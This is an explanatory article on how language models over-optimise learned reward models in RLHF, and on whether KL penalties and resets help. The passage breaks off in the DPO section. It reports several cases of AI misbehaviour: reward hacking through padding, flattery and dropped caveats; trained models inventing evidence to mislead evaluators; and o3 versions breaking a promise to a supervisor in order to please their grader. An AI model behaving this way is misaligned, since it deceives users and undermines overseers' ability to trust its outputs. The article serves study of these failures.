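# Over-optimisation of language models against learned reward models, and whether KL penalties and resets prevent it

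## Reward models, policies and the reference model

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising a language model's score but the model's answers stop improving or get worse. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train against a substitute, often a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would choose. The prediction is right more often than not, but training favours whatever scores highest, and the highest-scoring answers need not be the best ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it their target.

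The usual defence against over-optimisation is to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself. Several methods do this, and they differ in which model they update and which they keep fixed, so this section starts with the training loop.

The loop is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, train a reward model on human preferences, then optimise the language model against the reward model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied these steps to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Training recipes now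 have many more stages, and the numbers below are out of date, but the same parts are still in use.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text. Given a question about the capital of France, it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on prompts paired with good answers, adjusting its weights to make each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer more probable. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write such answers and used roughly 13,000 prompts. The result is the initial model, from which reinforcement learning starts.

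A demonstration shows one acceptable answer. It carries no information about which of two other answers is better, and that is what the next stage collects. The model writes several responses to one prompt and a person ranks them. In the InstructGPT project each ranking covered between four and nine responses, and since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, the 33,000 prompts in this stage went a long way. (The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them all together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, so they kept each prompt's pairs in one batch.)

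The reward model is itself a language model with its last layer swapped out. In place of probabilities for the next token, it produces a single number for a prompt x and a response y, written r(x, y). To connect that number to human choices, developers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

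If one response scores 3 and the other 2, the gap is 1. Since σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731, the model predicts that people will choose the first response 73% of the time. For gaps of 0, 2 and 3, the predictions are 50%, 88% and 95%.

Training fits the scores to the recorded choices by minimising a loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

With the gap of 1 from the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scored response and 1.31 if they chose the other one. Training pushes the two scores slightly further apart in the first case and pushes them together much harder in the second. If 73 people in 100 choose the higher-scored response, these pushes balance at a gap of about 1.

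The reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself, and researchers have to choose a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero, while Gao and colleagues shifted theirs so that the initial model's responses averaged zero.

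Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict human preferences by splitting their labellers into five groups and training on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Both figures are not far below the 72.6% rate at which labellers agreed with each other. A more serious limitation than accuracy is that most of the comparisons were between responses from the supervised models, so the reward model is extrapolating when it scores text unlike theirs.

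### Learned rewards, rules and judges

The score can come from a learned reward model, a rule-based reward or a language model acting as a judge. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) distinguish these sources in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and call them all proxy rewards. Training maximises the proxy reward and has no access to the true reward, which is the quality that the proxy should measure.

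A rule-based reward is a deterministic check, for instance a program that compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution. The program has to find the final answer in the response before checking it, so developers often add a second, smaller reward for putting the answer in a fixed format, such as between two tags. A judge is an existing language model prompted with the scoring criteria, the question, the response and, if there is one, the correct answer. Its written verdict becomes the reward. In one experiment, Ackermann and colleagues used a small language model as a judge to mark school maths answers from 1 to 5.

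Rules, language-model judges and learned reward models fail in different ways. Persuasive wording can't change a rule's score, but a rule covers only what somebody thought to check, and if it adds two rewards together, a model may earn the easier one and neglect the other. Judges can grade proofs and answers that have many equivalent forms, and can also weigh qualities such as clarity. But they are language models themselves, and certain odd formatting can make them misjudge an answer. Learned reward models are limited by their preference data. Most of the evidence on over-optimisation concerns learned reward models, and it may not apply unchanged to rules or judges.

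### Raising the score

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, written π. For a language model, π(y|x) is the probability of producing response y to prompt x, which is the product of the probabilities of y's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one score, which is simpler than in most reinforcement learning. No person takes part at this stage. For example, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without any human labels.

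REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, is the plainest algorithm for the job. It samples a response, takes its reward R, subtracts a baseline b, and changes the weights in the direction

(R − b) ∇ log π(y|x)

The second factor is the direction in weight space that makes the response more probable. The update follows that direction if the response's reward is above the baseline and goes the opposite way if it is below. A common baseline is the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. Subtracting it removes much of the noise in the update and leaves the expected direction essentially unchanged.

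PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, takes several update steps on each batch of responses, so after the first step the policy differs slightly from the one that wrote them. PPO therefore tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled, and sets a range around 1, say from 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token's ratio leaves this range in the direction that the reward favours, the token contributes no further gradient. PPO also trains a value model, which predicts from each point in a response how much reward is still to come, and uses these predictions as the baseline.

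Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value model, which is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). GRPO instead draws a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses have rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the best response gets a weight of +1.41, the worst gets −1.41, and the middle two have no effect. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division. Ackermann and colleagues use Dr. GRPO with a single update per batch, and note that this is equivalent to REINFORCE with the group's mean reward as the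 baseline.

So these algorithms are close relatives. None of them contains anything that would tell a real improvement from an error in the reward.

### Measuring and penalising distance

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Imagine a prompt with two possible responses, A and B. The initial model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then

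KL(policy‖initial) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.37 nats

If the policy had stayed at 0.5 each, the result would be zero. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it isn't a true distance, though people often call it one. Swapping the distributions in the example gives 0.51. RLHF nearly always uses the order shown, with the policy first. In this order, the divergence is large when the policy often produces outputs that were rare under the initial model. If the initial model had given A a probability of only 0.01, moving it to 0.9 would give a divergence of 3.8 nats. If the policy instead started from even probabilities and stopped producing B completely, the divergence would be only 0.69 nats.

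The KL divergence of the policy π from the reference model π_ref is a sum over every possible response, which is too large to compute for a real language model. Developers instead estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), which requires only the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text. By default, the reference model is a frozen copy of the initial model.

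The KL penalty turns this distance into a cost. Training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x))

The average E is over prompts and the policy's responses, the KL term is averaged over the same prompts, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that exactly maximises the objective is a reweighted version of the reference model. The formula can also be read as giving each response a reward of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). With β at 0.1, a response that is 150 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.1 × log 150, or about 0.5, from its score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 0.5-point difference in score changes an even split into a 62% preference. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, and a β of zero removes the penalty, so the policy is trained on the reward alone.

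Ouyang and colleagues subtracted the KL penalty from the reward at each token to limit over-optimisation. The original version of GRPO instead includes it in the objective as a separate term. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty, but many developers who train models to reason against rule-based rewards have dropped it. Ackermann and colleagues cite the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as having dropped it for this kind of training, and the Kimi team as having kept it for stability.

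PPO's clipping discourages the policy from moving far from a recent version of itself, as Gao and colleagues stress, while the KL penalty, with which it is easily confused, discourages movement away from the reference model. Many small updates, each within the clipping range, can still take the policy far from where it started.

This movement away from the initial model is called drift. KL divergence is one measure of it. Others are perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to a text, and the loss of abilities the model used to have. Even with a KL penalty, InstructGPT did worse after reinforcement learning than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

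Best-of-n sampling also optimises against a reward model, but without training anything. It draws n responses from an unchanged model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The selected responses follow a different distribution from the model's own, and Gao and colleagues compute its KL divergence from the original as log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 0.64 nats for four samples, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for 60,000, the most they tried. The divergence grows very slowly with n, while the compute needed grows in proportion to n. The method is convenient for experiments because it has no learning rate or clipping band to tune and the KL divergence is known in advance.

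### Averaged weights and two kinds of reset

A penalty acts on the policy's probabilities. Some other remedies act directly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they rely on an exponential moving average (EMA). Alongside the policy's weights θ, the developer stores a second set, θ_avg, and after every training step updates it:

θ_avg ← d θ_avg + (1 − d) θ

The decay d is a number slightly below 1. When d is 0.99, the newest weights make up 1% of the average, the weights from a hundred steps earlier about 0.4%, and the last 69 steps together account for half. The average therefore trails the policy and smooths out sudden changes in its weights. The average is a complete set of weights for a model of the same size, so one can load it and generate text from it.

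Two of the remedies are called resets, but they act in opposite directions. Elastic Reset periodically sets the policy to an exponential moving average (EMA) of its weights and the EMA to the initial model, which pulls the policy back towards its start. A reference reset leaves the policy unchanged and periodically moves the reference model forward to match it.

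## Why optimisation finds the reward model's errors

Over-optimisation results from the reward model's mistakes combined with selection for high scores. Every reward model overrates some responses and underrates others. If training reinforced responses at random, these errors would roughly cancel out. But training selects for high scores, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Selecting harder for the score therefore brings in more good responses and more overrated ones.

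### Selecting on a noisy score

In the simplest model of this effect, the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise:

proxy = truth + noise

Suppose truth and noise both follow normal distributions with mean zero. The expected truth is then a straight-line function of the proxy score s, and the slope of the line is the covariance of truth and proxy divided by the variance of the proxy. Because the noise is independent of the truth, that covariance is simply Var(truth), which gives

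E[truth | proxy = s] = s × Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(noise))

If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, a response with a proxy score of 3 has an expected true reward of 1.5. The two are interchangeable in this case, so each accounts for half of the score on average. A true reward of 3 with no noise would also produce a score of 3, but if both variances are 1, that combination is only about a tenth as likely as 1.5 of each. If the noise has three times the variance of the true reward, the expected true reward drops to 0.75.

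Best-of-n sampling shows what happens as selection gets harder. With both variances at 1, the winning response has these average rewards:

| Responses drawn | Proxy reward of the winner | True reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Each tenfold increase in sampling brings a smaller improvement, and the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward keeps widening, but the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues prove that the formula also holds approximately when the true reward is normally distributed and the noise stays within a narrow range, whatever the shape of the noise's distribution. They conclude that if this were the only effect, the true reward would always rise with the proxy reward.

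In their experiments it rose and then fell, so something else must cause the decline. One possibility is noise with a different distribution, one that produces rare but enormous errors, which a later section covers. The other possibilities all involve errors that depend on features of the response, so training can steer the language model towards them.

### How further optimisation makes answers worse

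Reward models learn from comparisons between fairly ordinary responses, and training moves the policy away from those responses. For example, suppose that the true quality of an answer is 6L − L², where L is its length in hundreds of words, so quality rises up to 300 words and then falls. If no answer in the preference data is longer than 200 words, the longer answer in a pair is always better, and a reward model could fit the data well with the straight line 4L. The reward model's score and the true quality are both 8 at 200 words, but they are 12 and 9 at 300 words, and 20 and 5 at 500 words. Beyond 300 words, the policy can keep increasing its score by writing longer answers, even though they are getting worse.

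Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), who sorted the effects of Goodhart's law into four classes, call this kind of failure extremal. Gao and colleagues expect that it accounts for most of the decline in their experiments, though they did not isolate its effect. They also report that in other experiments their optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that, for reward models in general, optimisation pushes the policy into regions that the training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

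A feature can also accompany quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length. A policy that then pads its answers gets a higher score without becoming more informative. The true reward declines when the feature makes answers worse. Padding makes the main point harder to find, jargon confuses readers, and vague claims take the place of specific ones. If the feature were harmless, the true reward would only level off. Training often finds such features first because they are usually easier to produce than quality.

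Reinforcement learning then makes the high-scoring responses it finds more common. Under best-of-n, a peculiar response that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts stays that rare among the candidates. In reinforcement learning, if that response scores highly, the next batch contains more like it, including some that take the peculiarity further. If their share doubled thirteen times, it would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 80% of responses. The people who compared responses for the preference data almost certainly never saw one like it, so the data didn't correct its score. The score usually isn't corrected later either, because the reward model usually stays fixed during training.

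In a single update, the damage from a reward model's error depends on whether it moves a response from below the group's mean reward to above it, or the reverse. Suppose four responses to a prompt have true rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the reward model overrates the worst one by 2 points. The proxy rewards are then 3, 2, 2 and 3, with a mean of 2.5. The worst response scores +0.5 relative to the mean, when it should have scored −1. Training therefore makes it more likely, and makes the two middle responses less likely even though they are better.

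Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the assumption that such flipped signs are often what causes the problem. They note that it gets worse when there is little preference data and when the policy drifts from the data that the reward model learned from. Their method estimates how fragile each sign is. A reward model's last layer computes a weighted sum of a response's internal features, h, and the smallest change to those weights that would flip the sign for response j is

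Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖

where Aⱼ is the response's reward minus the group's mean and h̄ is the average of the group's features. A sign is fragile if the reward is close to the mean even though the response differs greatly from the others in its features. Ono and colleagues gave the responses with fragile signs less weight in the update. In most of their tests on summarisation and instruction-following, a stronger reward model standing in for human judgement then preferred the resulting policy to those from competing methods. That supports their assumption, although a method can work for reasons other than the one that inspired it.

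### Length, lists, flattery and confidence

To find out which features reward models overrate, researchers can change one feature of a response while keeping the rest the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had traces of rewriting. In one pair, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became a claim that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with the preferences of four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

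The reward models scored the list version higher 89.5% of the time and the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time. The preference for lists may not be an error, since people liked the lists too and disagreed with the reward models on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs. The reward models scored the flattering version higher about as often as the human judges chose it, which was about 50% of the time, but the commercial models chose it roughly 75–85% of the time.

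Some of this comes from the preference data. All four reward models learned from the same collection, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its comparisons. When only one of the two responses used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models greatly amplified these mild tendencies. On the rewritten pairs, the exaggerated features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

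Some of these errors have changed in newer reward models but not disappeared. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. To test for length bias, they gave each model a wrong answer and a correct answer to a school maths problem, then made the correct answer nearly three times as long. An older model became more likely to choose the correct answer when it was longer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated their data to remove a preference for length, showed the opposite bias and became less likely to choose it.

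All five models also preferred a direct wrong answer to a wrong answer that began by admitting uncertainty. When the researchers put such an admission before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Training against such a score therefore rewards a policy for dropping its caveats, even when its answer is wrong. Fein and colleagues also tested for flattery, using only questions that each reward model could answer correctly without a suggestion from the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured agreeing with the user between 24% and 63% of the time.

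Correcting these biases one at a time can lead training to exploit the errors that remain. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reward Bias Substitution* when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a KL penalty. In some runs they also deducted points for length. The strongest deduction cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the deduction, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the deduction caused the harm. The model probably learned to hedge less because hedging takes words and earned no extra reward.

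Routine checks can miss this kind of substitution because they usually test a reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can reliably show whether a correction has removed a bias or merely moved it to another feature, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. The reward model's important scores are those it gives to responses the trained policy will write, and the fixed set may contain few of those responses.

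### When people make the same errors

Even a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. Gao and colleagues point out that labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. Their experiments could not capture these mistakes because a reward model supplied the labels.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each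 looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The rollout finished on 25 April and the rollback began on 28 April. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Still, the trial users' approval was misleading, which is what we would expect if people rate highly the same flattery that the reward favours.

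In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO to answer questions about long stories, with an argument for the chosen answer, and to write programs. For the questions, they tried two learned reward models, one specific to the task and one based on general chat preferences. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program.

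After training, evaluators approved more of the outputs, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setting, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The evaluators' false-positive rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that they accepted, rose in every setting:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
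| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly. In one case it invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that people struggled to read, so they relied on a few simple tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

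The set-up has serious flaws, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to a few hundred. They estimate that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were given none of the story, so their scores could reflect how convincing an argument sounded but not whether the story supported it. Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer Llama model as the policy, giving both the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

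They corrected only this one setting and did not repeat the human study, so their results do not overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. The experiment shows what training can produce when the reward cannot track correctness and only persuasion can improve. It is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF does the same when the reward model has enough information to track correctness.

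### Models that reason about their grader

Optimisation can find the reward model's errors even if the policy has no idea that it is being scored. The last of Manheim and Garrabrant's classes, adversarial, covers a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, and in 2022 Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this. More recent models sometimes reason explicitly about what their grader will reward. It is hard to measure how much this reasoning affects their behaviour, because a model that aims at the grader's approval acts the same as one that aims at the intended goal whenever the grader rewards that goal.

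Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned copies of each on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one experiment, they taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish a coding task only by using it.

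The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The pattern was similar for harmless matters of coding style, where later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership on average across 14 evaluations, though the trend was weak or uncertain on some. Behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which suggests the models had not simply become better at absorbing the documents.

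The run trained o3 for capabilities, with graders such as automatic code checks, so the result is not specific to learned reward models. It also comes from unfinished versions of o3, not the one OpenAI released. But it adds a way for training to find a proxy's errors. A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader can change its behaviour as soon as those beliefs change, whereas a policy that only repeats what scored well has to come across each error by chance.

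## Measuring over-optimisation with a stand-in for human judgement

The most direct way to measure over-optimisation is to train a series of policies, each optimised harder against the reward model than the last, and ask people to judge them all. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) did this for summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained policies with PPO at a range of KL penalties, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the labellers' approval fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually policies with higher reward-model scores wrote worse summaries.

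Each point on such a curve takes many human comparisons, and fitting a formula takes many curves. People also work too slowly to keep up with a training run. For these reasons, nearly all earlier studies of over-optimisation used an artificial judge, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes.

### The gold-model design

Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold reward model and whose scores they treated as the truth. The policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, the gold model scored both, and the response with the higher score always counted as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers held back 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion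 parameters on the rest, then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy reward and the gold reward throughout.

All the proxies are smaller than the gold model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reused this design in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and explained that the size difference imitates reality, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

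Most of the experiments used a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues optimised it with best-of-n and with PPO, and used a KL penalty in only one set of runs, which the next section covers. They scaled the gold rewards to a variance of 1.

Researchers can measure best-of-n at every value of n from one batch of responses, which takes less computation than generating fresh responses for each value. Suppose the policy writes four responses and the proxy ranks them. They form six pairs, in which the top response wins three times, the second twice, the third once and the last never. The average gold reward of best-of-2 is therefore a weighted average of the four gold rewards, with weights of 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. For best-of-3 the weights are 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) explains this estimator, which came from the company's earlier WebGPT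 project.

### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the initial model:

d = √KL(π‖π_init)

Taking the square root of the KL divergence makes d behave more like an ordinary distance. For example, shifting the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 by δ gives a KL divergence of δ²/2. Doubling the shift therefore quadruples the KL divergence but only doubles d.

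Two formulas fitted the average gold reward R, which starts at zero:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. A larger α means a steeper rise, and a larger β means that the reward model's errors offset the gains sooner. Gao and colleagues suggest that ordinary noise lowers α, and that the failures on unfamiliar responses described earlier mostly determine β.

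To find the peak of each curve, set its slope to zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/2β

The gold reward reaches its maximum of α²/4β at d = α/2β. (One figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum reward.) The reward returns to zero at d = α/β, where the distance is twice as large as at the peak and the KL divergence is four times as large.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

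d = exp(α/β − 1)

At this distance the bracket in the formula equals β, which makes the peak gold reward β times the peak distance. All the gain is lost when the bracket reaches zero. That happens at log d = α/β, or

d = exp(α/β) = e × exp(α/β − 1)

The predicted score falls back to the initial model's score at e times the distance at which it peaks. Since KL divergence is the square of d, the KL divergence there is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak, for any α and β. Beyond this point, the formula predicts that the policy will score lower than the initial model.

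Here is an example with invented coefficients:

| | Best-of-n (α = 1, β = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (α = 0.6, β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats | 55 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| KL divergence when the gain is gone | 25 nats | 403 nats |

With these numbers, best-of-n would peak at about 1,400 responses per prompt and lose all its gain at about 200 billion. Nobody could sample that many, so in practice best-of-n shows only the start of the decline, while reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit and can show more of it.

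The second law also shows how much gold reward a run loses by stopping too early or too late. At x times the peak distance, the gold reward is x(1 − log x) times its peak value. A run that stops at half the peak KL divergence gets 95% of the maximum gain, and one that stops at double gets 92%. At four times the peak KL divergence, only 61% is left. The top of the curve is fairly flat, so a developer doesn't need to find the peak exactly, but going far past it loses much of the gain.

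The evidence for the best-of-n law is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They tested the reinforcement learning law less strictly, by fitting it to the early part of each curve and comparing it with the rest. This law can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. A version with log(1 + d) fixes the slope but extrapolated much worse, and a power law needed a third coefficient. Neither law has a derivation, and the researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

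### What the best-of-n formula assumes

The horizontal axis of the best-of-n curves comes from the formula for KL divergence given earlier, which is short enough to derive. Let u be the share of the model's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over winning responses:

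KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n for the winner.

The derivation assumes that each response is so improbable that the model almost never writes the same one twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that without this assumption the formula gives only an upper bound. If a model has just two possible responses and they are equally likely, selection can at most make the better one certain, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula, however, gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

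They also prove that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. At n = 1,000, this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no response is more likely than 1 in 20 million. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short factual answers often don't. When they don't, a best-of-n curve can exaggerate how far the selected responses have moved from the initial model, though its gold rewards are still correct.

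### Reward model size, data and policy size

Gao and colleagues next varied the size of the reward model, keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. Larger reward models led to higher gold rewards, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted reward models of every size, and only β changed, falling as the reward models grew.

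The peak distance depends exponentially on β, so a small fall in β moves the peak much further out. In the invented example, reducing β from 0.20 to 0.18 nearly doubles the KL divergence at the peak, from 55 to 106 nats, and raises the peak gold reward by about a quarter. A small error in estimating β therefore puts the predicted peak far from the true one.

More preference data also gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, but the coefficients followed no clean pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger reward models improved faster above this threshold but did not need much less data to reach it. That finding contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be a quirk of their set-up. Four passes over one dataset gave the same gold reward as a single pass, while one pass over four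 times as many comparisons gave a much higher reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found little sign that the larger one exploited the reward model more effectively. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are small and old by current standards.

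### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial model than best-of-n did, both to reach the same gold reward and before the gold reward started to fall. Best-of-n only chooses among the initial model's responses, whereas each reinforcement learning update builds on the previous one. Without a KL penalty, the reinforcement learning model's divergence from the initial model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

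Some of this movement doesn't affect quality. Suppose the initial model begins half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training eliminates one of them. This adds 0.69 nats of KL divergence and makes the answers neither better nor worse. Ten independent changes of this kind add 6.9 nats, which is more than the 5.9 nats from choosing the best of 1,000 responses. Conversely, a small, targeted change can transform a model's behaviour while adding very little KL divergence.

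The two methods look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning then starts with a wider gap between proxy and gold reward but reaches a higher peak gold reward. KL divergence still works well for comparing runs of a single method. But a method that gives better answers than another at 20 nats isn't necessarily less prone to over-optimisation, since more of the other's divergence may come from changes that don't affect answer quality.

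### Methods without a separate reward model

Some methods train directly on preference data and skip the reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the policy that exactly maximises the reward minus the KL penalty:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here β is again the strength of the KL penalty. Solving for the reward gives β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards, so this term cancels, leaving a loss that contains the policy itself:

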